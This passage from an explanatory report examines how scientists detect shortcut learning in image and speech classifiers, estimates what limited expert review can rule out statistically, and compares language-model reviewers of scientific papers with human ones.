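(SmoothGrad averages the gradients for many slightly noisy copies of the image.) Most participants said that the heat maps for the model that relied on backgrounds did not highlight what they expected, but some recommended the model anyway. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its answers were wrong. A successful shortcut produces correct answers, so reviewers can't detect it that way. Adebayo and colleagues note that people may have relied on the answers because dog breeds are familiar, and might behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

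In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate a dog-breed model in a similar way. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told some participants about possible artefacts and did not tell the others. The median ratings are below.

| Explanation | Not told: normal model | Not told: faulty model | Told: normal model | Told: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
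| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Among participants who were not told about possible artefacts, each explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3. The drop was statistically significant, but 3 is the middle of the scale, not a rejection. Adebayo and colleagues stress that participants rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2, only when they knew about possible artefacts and saw the concept test.

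Even that result is weaker than it looks, because with the concept test the warning lowered the median rating by one point for the normal model as well. The warning may have made people more suspicious of both models without helping them tell the two apart. Warned participants who saw no explanation rated the normal model lower than the faulty one, so single-point differences deserve caution. The participants were judging dog photographs, and the study did not test how well radiologists would do with the X-rays.

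*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods. It also concerns artefacts unknown to the user, and measures how explanations from faulty models differ from those of normal ones. Such a difference means that the explanations contain information about the artefact, but the experiments with participants are more relevant to whether a person with a single model would notice it.

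### When experts did find faults

Dermatologists have used a different kind of explanation to find unexpected faults in classifiers. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, examined five classifiers meant to distinguish melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless lookalikes. They used generative models to alter each picture until the classifier's output changed, then asked dermatologists how the pictures differed. Some differences were in features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. Others, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance, should not affect the diagnosis.

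The colour balance affects every pixel, so a heat map could hardly have revealed it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) lists other things heat maps can miss, such as a model's sensitivity to an object's size or position and its response to something that is absent.

Their own method also generates altered images, but the expert answers a narrower question about them. In one test, the classifier had to recognise smiling faces, and the researchers had added a copyright tag that was usually more opaque on smiling faces. The software alters a picture until the classifier's answer changes from "smiling" to "not smiling", and the expert only has to say whether the smile has gone. If the person is still smiling, the classifier must be responding to something else. The researchers then add the altered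 picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the classifier.

The expert therefore doesn't have to suspect the tag or know anything about machine learning. But judging thousands of pictures by hand is impractical, so for large experiments Bender and colleagues replace the expert with a program that has privileged information, such as a model trained on data without the artefact. These results show what a nearly perfect judge could achieve, and a dermatologist might do worse, especially when tired.

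Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that shortcuts are also widespread in models trained without labels, including ones that detect defects in industrial products. They developed explanation techniques for these models and checked their findings by changing the mix of data, which significantly reduced the models' performance. Such faults can spread because many other models use the features that these models learn. Bender and colleagues mention large pathology models whose features reflect the make of the scanner and how a laboratory prepared its samples.

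The investigators in these studies could test their suspicions, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' participants could only look at fixed explanations and rate a model. The investigators compared altered pictures with the originals or changed the data and measured the effect, and the dermatologists also knew which features of a lesion matter.

An audit reports the faults its experts found, but nobody knows how many they missed. Studies that plant artefacts can count the misses, but they have done so only for heat maps, concept tests and influential examples. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. To find out how often altered images reveal an unknown artefact, researchers could plant artefacts in skin pictures and have dermatologists who haven't been told about them carry out the audit.

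### Recordings classified from their silences

Altered images help only if the expert can see the difference. Similarly, a clinician listening to a recording of a patient pays attention to words, pauses and voice, and may not notice a faint hum. If the hum runs through the whole recording, a heat map could highlight the moments when the patient is speaking even if the model relies on the hum, and the clinician would have no reason to object.

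Many researchers have trained models to detect Alzheimer's disease from speech using the Pitt corpus, in which people describe the "Cookie Theft" picture, a kitchen scene. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, trained a neural network on different parts of these recordings. They did the same with recordings of Mandarin speakers describing the picture. The table gives the percentage accuracy on held-out recordings.

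| Recordings | Everything | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 97.2 | 90.3 | 98.9 |
| Pitt, noise removed | 82.0 | 77.4 | 63.1 |
| Mandarin | 81.0 | 73.5 | 57.3 |

The network performed best on the Pitt recordings when it was given only the silent stretches. Long pauses can be a real symptom of Alzheimer's, so Liu and colleagues removed information about pause length by joining all the silent stretches of a recording and using only the first 35 seconds. They conclude that the network was detecting background noise and other recording conditions that differed between patients and healthy people.

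Removing steady noise and equalising the volume reduced the accuracy for silence to 63.1 per cent. The same processing hardly affected the Mandarin results, which suggests that it left the useful information in the speech intact. The researchers write that they could easily tell patients from healthy people in the Pitt recordings by looking at plots of the sound frequencies in two silent segments.

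The silence-only network is only a control model, and a network trained on speech might not use the same shortcut. Liu and colleagues checked this by training a network only on the participants' voices and testing it on the interviewers'. It was 83.1 per cent accurate at identifying which interviewers were talking to a patient, compared with 64.1 per cent in Mandarin. Differences in how interviewers speak to patients could explain some of this, but the interviewers also shared the room and equipment with the participants.

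Researchers can run these tests without guessing what the artefact is. They only need to know which parts of the input cannot contain the relevant information, then check whether a model still performs well with the other parts removed. They can do the same with some images. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, cite work on chest X-rays in which some COVID-19 classifiers performed just as well with the lungs covered.

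Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same problem in five other speech collections. They trained simple classifiers on whole recordings, on the parts without detected speech, and on the first second, which often contains only silence or an experimenter's voice. The scores below are weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1. They are for classifiers trained on one of the study's three sets of sound features.

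| Collection | Task | Speakers | Whole recording | No speech | First second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 112 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 37 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 128 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.71 |

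The results for MDVR-KCL and UCLASS are less clear than those for the Pitt corpus. On MDVR-KCL, the classifier did much worse without speech. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so the score there shows only that background sound reveals where a recording was made. A classifier can use this as a shortcut when patients and healthy people are recorded in different places.

For depression, similar scores may mean that neither classifier learned much. About 76 per cent of the DAIC-WOZ participants are not depressed, so a program that always answered "not depressed" would have a weighted F1 score of about 0.66. With another set of features, the classifiers scored 0.66 on whole recordings and 0.67 without speech.

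The evidence of a shortcut is strongest for TORGO, but the test set was a fifth of its 15 speakers, or only three people. The software also used a strict threshold for detecting speech, so it may have classified some weak or slurred speech as silence. Jouaiti and Ma say their tests do not identify the source of the cues or show that recording conditions explain all of a classifier's performance.

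They also applied an explanation method to the TORGO classifiers. It ranked loudness features highest, and loudness can depend on the microphone's position and settings, so they gave all the recordings the same average loudness. The method then highlighted features of the voice that seem more relevant to impaired speech. Yet a classifier trained only on the parts without speech still scored 0.92, so equalising the loudness had not removed the shortcut.

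## What occasional review costs and how much it can detect

Even an expert who would recognise a fault has to see it first. When scientists check only a small part of a model's output, the size of that part limits what they can find, and they can calculate the limits with elementary probability.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a model gets a share *p* of its answers wrong, and an expert checks *n* answers picked at random. Each is correct with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them are correct is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. If the expert finds no errors, the 95 per cent upper limit on the error rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean result only 5 per cent likely:

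(1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If n independent, randomly chosen checks find no errors, we can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. (The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded up from 2.996.) Thirty clean checks put the error rate below about 10 per cent, and 300 put it below 1 per cent.

A fault that affects a share *p* of cases turns up at least once in *n* checks with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>.

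| Share of cases affected | 30 checks | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 99% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% | >99.9% |
| 0.5% | 14% | 39% | 78% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Someone who checks 100 cases has a 39 per cent chance of seeing a fault that affects one case in 200. Seeing it once may not be enough to identify the fault, since a single odd answer looks like an ordinary mistake. The chance of seeing it at least twice is 9 per cent.

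The table's figures also hold only if the reviewer recognises the fault every time. If the reviewer recognises it in a share *s* of the affected cases, the effective rate is *sp*. When *s* is one half, the 39 per cent falls to 22 per cent. For a shortcut that gives correct answers, such as recognising the laboratory that made a molecule, *s* is close to zero, so a larger sample hardly helps.

The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every check succeeds. The enzyme program DeepECtransformer passed all three of its laboratory tests. If the true success rate were 37 per cent, three random tests would all succeed 5 per cent of the time (0.37³), so three successes let us conclude only that the rate is above 37 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Even that limit doesn't apply here, because the three tested predictions were not drawn at random from all the predictions.

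### Counting what a model missed

Objects that a model wrongly rejects are harder to count than those it wrongly selects, because they are scattered among everything else it rejected. The random sample of 40,000 Euclid targets contained 31 lenses. A count *k* of rare, independent events has a standard deviation of about √*k*, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 31 ± 11, or ±35 per cent.

The networks had missed 10 of the 31. Because this count is small, its interval is lopsided, from 4.8 to 18.4, which scales up to between 130 and 500 missed lenses among all 1,086,554 targets. Estimates for subgroups are less certain. Lines and colleagues based their figure of 45 grade A lenses missed by Zoobot on two finds, so its 68 per cent range runs from 19 to 88. *Mass-to-light ratio of elliptical galaxies* (2026) uses a stricter selection of "golden" lenses, and the 40,000 images contained only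 six. Even if the networks had selected all six, the lower limit on their completeness would be only 61 per cent.

The Euclid search of 2026 covered 68 million objects, and its organisers showed volunteers 50,000 random ones regardless of their scores. Volunteers and experts found no grade A lenses and one grade B lens among the 49,876 of these that the networks had rejected. By the rule above, the rate of recognisable grade A lenses among rejected objects is below 3/49,876, or 0.006 per cent. The networks rejected 60 million objects in total, so they could have missed up to 3,600 such lenses. Volunteers also forward to the experts only about half of the less obvious grade A lenses, which doubles the limit to 7,200.

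Holloway and colleagues use a slightly different calculation. Their best estimate is 490 missed grade A lenses, and their range extends to about 5,800, nearly as many as the 6,073 that the search found. For grades A and B together, they estimate 5,300 missed lenses based on the single grade B lens, with a range from 400 to 21,700. Volunteers classified 300,000 objects in the whole search, but they would have to look through about 720,000 random images without finding a grade A lens to bring the simple limit for that grade down to 500.

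### Hours of review

Walmsley and colleagues point out that a model with 99.9 per cent accuracy produces a thousand false positives from a million galaxies, and 100,000 from 100 million. If six experts each spend two seconds on every false positive, the larger set takes them about 330 hours in total. At the rate in the Euclid sample, 100 million galaxies also contain about 79,000 recognisable lenses. If the model selects them all, the experts have to check those too, and the total rises to about 600 hours.

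A reviewer can dismiss an obvious spiral in two seconds, but a doubtful case takes longer. At thirty seconds an image, reviewing the false positives alone would take one person 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. In the 2026 search, 67 experts gave some 30,000 objects about ten grades each, or roughly 4,500 grades per expert.

Other checks take much longer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026; a different group from DeepECtransformer's developers), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from reviews of scientific papers, or nine and a half minutes per criticism. The A-Lab spent 17 days trying to make 58 compounds, about seven hours each. The table shows how long 300 checks would take at these rates, enough to put an error rate below 1 per cent if none found an error.

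| Check | Time per case | Time for 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Six experts glance at an image | 12 seconds | 1 hour |
| A scientist rates one criticism | 9.5 minutes | 48 hours |
| A robotic laboratory tries to make one compound | 7 hours | 88 days |

The last row leaves out the work of building the laboratory and of identifying what it made, which the dispute over its products showed is also needed. Researchers therefore run far fewer physical checks. Rojas and colleagues cite a campaign to take spectra of 79 lens candidates. Even if all 79 had proved to be lenses, the upper limit on the share of false candidates would have been 3.7 per cent.

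### Alerts from the Rubin Observatory

In some fields, people could look at only a tiny fraction of the output. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile photographs the southern sky repeatedly, and its software sends out an alert for each change it detects. Some alerts come from exploding stars or asteroids, and others come from flaws in the images. Global Science's *Dal Vera C. Rubin i primi alert dal monitoraggio in tempo reale* (2026) reports 800,000 alerts for the night of 24 February 2026. *GOATS* (2026), which describes software for following up alerts with other telescopes, reports about one million and two million alerts on two test nights a few days earlier.

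UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) announced on 30 June that the Rubin Observatory's ten-year survey had officially begun. Live Science's *Vera C. Rubin Observatory sends scientists 800,000 alerts in just one night* gives an expected volume of 7 million alerts a night, and the *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) gives up to 10 million. Actual numbers vary widely. Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) lists only 23,301 good detections, from 17 processed visits to parts of the sky, because a repair to the camera's cooling system had closed the telescope for eleven nights.

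Reviewing one night's 7 million alerts at two seconds each would take 3,900 hours, or nearly 500 people working eight-hour shifts. They would also be too late for the fastest events. Programs called brokers filter the alerts instead. In the February test, astronomers used filters that required, among other things, a reliability score above 0.9. They picked their first alert within 7 minutes of its timestamp and triggered the first follow-up observation within 21 minutes of Rubin generating the alert.

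One person could still check 300 random alerts in ten minutes. If the software had classified all of them correctly, its error rate would probably be below 1 per cent, which could still mean up to 70,000 errors a night. Thirty nights of checks without an error would lower that limit to about 2,300 a night, but only if the error rate stayed the same. During the November closure, the team updated the software that controls the telescope's optics and covered sources of stray light inside the dome. Such changes can remove some artefacts and introduce others, so earlier checks may be little guide to how accurately the software classifies later alerts.

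### Choosing which cases to check

Reviewers can learn more from the same number of checks if they don't choose all the cases with equal probability. One option is to sample by the model's score. In a small test area, Holloway and colleagues took all of each network's 2,000 highest-scoring objects, half of the next 4,000 and a quarter of the next 8,000. Each lens found in the second group then counts as two and each one in the third as four. Suppose reviewers find 400, 100 and 30 lenses in the three groups. The estimated total is

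400 + 2 × 100 + 4 × 30 = 720,

with a standard error of 24. A uniform random sample of 6,000 from the same 14,000 objects would give a standard error of 31. It would also find only about 309 lenses for the catalogue, compared with 530.

For each network, the organisers used the test to find the rank at which only 8 per cent of objects were lenses of grade A or B. They sent volunteers everything above that rank in the rest of the survey. The volunteers first sorted the objects into lenses and non-lenses, then graded the promising ones.

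To measure what this second stage lost, experts graded 781 of the 14,315 better-scoring objects that volunteers had rejected there, and gave 369 an A or B. Together with a few objects from a lower band, these gave an estimate of 7,000 lost lenses (range 6,350 to 7,780). Checking fewer than a thousand well-chosen images therefore measured this loss to within about 10 per cent, while checking 50,000 random ones left the networks' losses almost unknown. The organisers had set the threshold so high because experts could not grade more objects.

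Sampling by score works only if every object has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. A team that never looks at low-scoring objects will miss any kind of lens that the model always scores low.

Another option is to check cases on which two models disagree. Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers are each wrong 2 per cent of the time, and both are wrong on the same 0.5 per cent of cases. They disagree on 3 per cent of cases, and the first classifier is wrong in half of those. Checking a hundred random cases would find about two of its errors, while checking a hundred disagreements would find about fifty. But checking disagreements will never find the errors that both classifiers make, which are a quarter of each one's total. Models that learn from the same labels may share a much larger fraction of their errors.

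Organisers can also mix known cases into the material to measure how often reviewers recognise them. If reviewers find 40 of 50 known lenses, they probably find about 80 per cent of the new ones too, so finding 16 new lenses suggests that the material contained about 20. This assumes that the known cases are as hard to recognise as the new ones.

The choice of known cases can greatly change the estimated total. Holloway and colleagues applied the thresholds of the 2026 search to the volunteers' scores for three sets of lenses from earlier searches. The volunteers would have kept 64 per cent of the first set, 44 per cent of the second and 48 per cent of the third. A team that had found 1,000 lenses would estimate a total of about 1,560 from the first figure and 2,270 from the second. All three figures may be too high for lenses that no search has found.

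### Correcting a model's average with a few expert labels

Scientists often want an average or a share across a whole collection rather than a list of errors. Treating the model's labels as true gives a precise estimate that may be biased, while using only the expert labels gives an unbiased but imprecise one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) presents a way to combine both sets of labels.

Let *f* be the model's label for a case and *y* the expert's. Experts label *n* cases picked at random, and another *N* cases have only the model's label. The formula for a mean, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives it in different notation, is

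estimate = (*λ*/*N*) Σ *f*<sub>j</sub> + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*<sub>i</sub> − *λf*<sub>i</sub>),

where the first sum runs over the cases without expert labels and the second over those with them. The number *λ* sets how much weight the model gets. At *λ* = 0 the formula uses only the experts' labels. At *λ* = 1 it takes the model's average and adds the average difference between expert and model. For any fixed *λ* the estimate is unbiased, even if the model is not.

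Suppose a model calls 30 per cent of 100,000 galaxies spirals. Experts look at 400 others from the same collection and call 26 per cent of them spirals, while the model calls 31 per cent of those 400 spirals. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is

30 + (26 − 31) = 25 per cent.

The precision depends on how often the model and the experts disagree. If the model wrongly labels 28 of the 400 galaxies as spirals and misses 8 real spirals, the 95 per cent margin is ±2.9 percentage points, compared with ±4.3 from the expert labels alone. Without the model, experts would need to label about 880 galaxies to reach the same margin.

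With the best choice of *λ* and a very large *N*, the variance is 1 − *ρ*² times what the expert labels alone would give, where *ρ* is the correlation between the two sets of labels. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred expert labels give the same precision as about 280 would alone. At 0.3 they match only 110, so a poor model saves very few expert labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for calculating in advance how many expert labels a study needs. It also warns that researchers who count predictions as expert labels will plan samples that are too small.

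A poor model can make the combined estimate less accurate than the expert labels alone, because researchers usually have to estimate the best *λ* from the same few labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated how high the correlation must be for the combined estimate to be more accurate. For normally distributed data, it must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of expert labels. This minimum is 0.1 with 102 labels and 1/3 with 11.

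Hogg and Villar's stellar ages need this sort of correction because their model's errors shifted the averages without showing up in single stars. Researchers would have to correct separately at each distance from the galactic centre, because the bias changes with distance. They also shouldn't correct a model with the labels that trained it, because models usually fit their training examples better than new ones, which would make the correction too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a method for researchers who have only one small set of labels. They divide the labels into parts, train a model on all but one part, use the remaining part for the correction, and repeat until they have used every part for the correction.

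The method helps little with very rare objects if experts label random cases. Four hundred random Euclid targets would probably not include a single lens, leaving nothing to correct the model with. Researchers can combine the method with sampling by score, as long as they weight each label to account for its chance of selection.

### When reviewers share the model's mistakes

All these calculations treat the expert's label as the truth. Reviewers make mistakes too, and the consequences depend on whether they make the same ones as the model. Suppose a model answers yes or no and is wrong in a share *m* of cases, while the reviewer is wrong in a share *r*. If their errors are independent, they disagree in a share

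*d* = *m*(1 − *r*) + *r*(1 − *m*)

of cases. With both error rates at 10 per cent, they disagree on 18 per cent, so anyone who blames the model for every disagreement will think it nearly twice as bad as it is. But known cases can reveal *r*, and the true rate then follows from

*m* = (*d* − *r*)/(1 − 2*r*) = (0.18 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.10.

Now suppose the reviewer also makes half of the model's mistakes. Each is still wrong 10 per cent of the time, but they disagree on only 10 per cent of cases, and the formula gives an error rate of zero. If they share all their mistakes, they never disagree, so no number of checks by this reviewer would uncover those mistakes.

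Prediction-powered inference has the same weakness. It estimates the average of the labels that experts would give, so any bias in those labels remains in the estimate. When the model shares that bias, its predictions agree with the experts' labels more often and the confidence interval narrows, which makes the wrong answer look more certain.

A model and its reviewers are likely to make the same mistakes when the model has learned from the reviewers' grades, or when both rely on the same database, as with the mislabelled enzymes. Reviewers may also lean towards the model's answer if they see it before they decide. Hiding the answer prevents this, but it doesn't remove the other two causes. Measuring a spectrum or running an experiment in living cells takes far longer than getting a second opinion on an image or a database entry, but the errors are less closely related to the model's.

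### Automated reviewers

Language models could review far more cases than people can, and some can also explain their answers. *Textual interpretation of transient image classifications from large language models* (2025) describes a test of this on images of transients, the short-lived events that Rubin's alerts are meant to flag. A written explanation gives an astronomer something to compare with the image, but it comes from the same model as the answer, so it isn't an independent check. A model that mistakes a flaw in the image for a supernova may describe the supernova convincingly. At about four words a second, a fifty-word explanation also takes 12 seconds to read, six times as long as a glance at the image.

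Kim and colleagues provide better evidence on how automated reviewers compare with human ones, though they studied reviews of scientific papers, not of a model's predictions. They collected the official reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals and had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts. Scientists in each paper's field then judged whether each criticism was correct, important and supported by enough evidence.

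GPT-5.2 met all three standards in 60.0 per cent of its criticisms, compared with 48.2 per cent for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models' rates did not differ significantly from that reviewer's. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the highest-rated reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. About a quarter of the models' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned.

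The design favoured the models in two ways. The researchers limited them to five criticisms per paper, and they averaged 4.2, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who reports only the strongest points will have a higher share of good ones. The researchers also required the models to support each criticism with quotations, which helps on the evidence standard, whereas the human reviewers had written for editors and authors without knowing about that standard. The papers and their reviews were published between 2020 and 2025, so some may also have been in the models' training data.

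Pairs of AI reviewers also shared more of their criticisms (21.0 per cent) than pairs of human reviewers did (3.1 per cent). Kim and colleagues identified 16 weaknesses in the AI reviewers that the human reviewers did not share. The three that caused most of the incorrect criticisms were poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and treating minor issues as serious. The researchers conclude that AI reviewers can complement human reviewers but not replace them.

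Similar reviewers add less than their number suggests. If the errors of *k* reviewers have an average correlation *c*, their combined judgement is as precise as that of

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.2, ten reviewers are worth 3.6, and no number of them is worth more than 5. (The overlap figures are not correlations, so they can't go straight into this formula.) Running the same model a hundred times may therefore reveal little more than running it a few times.

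A team can still use an automated reviewer without trusting it. To estimate how often a scientific model is wrong, the team has the reviewer judge every prediction and experts judge a random sample. The reviewer's verdicts serve as *f* in the prediction-powered formula, and the experts' verdicts serve as *y*. If the reviewer is too harsh on minor faults, as Kim and colleagues found, the experts' sample corrects the estimated error rate. The team still doesn't learn which of the reviewer's verdicts are wrong among the predictions the experts didn't judge.
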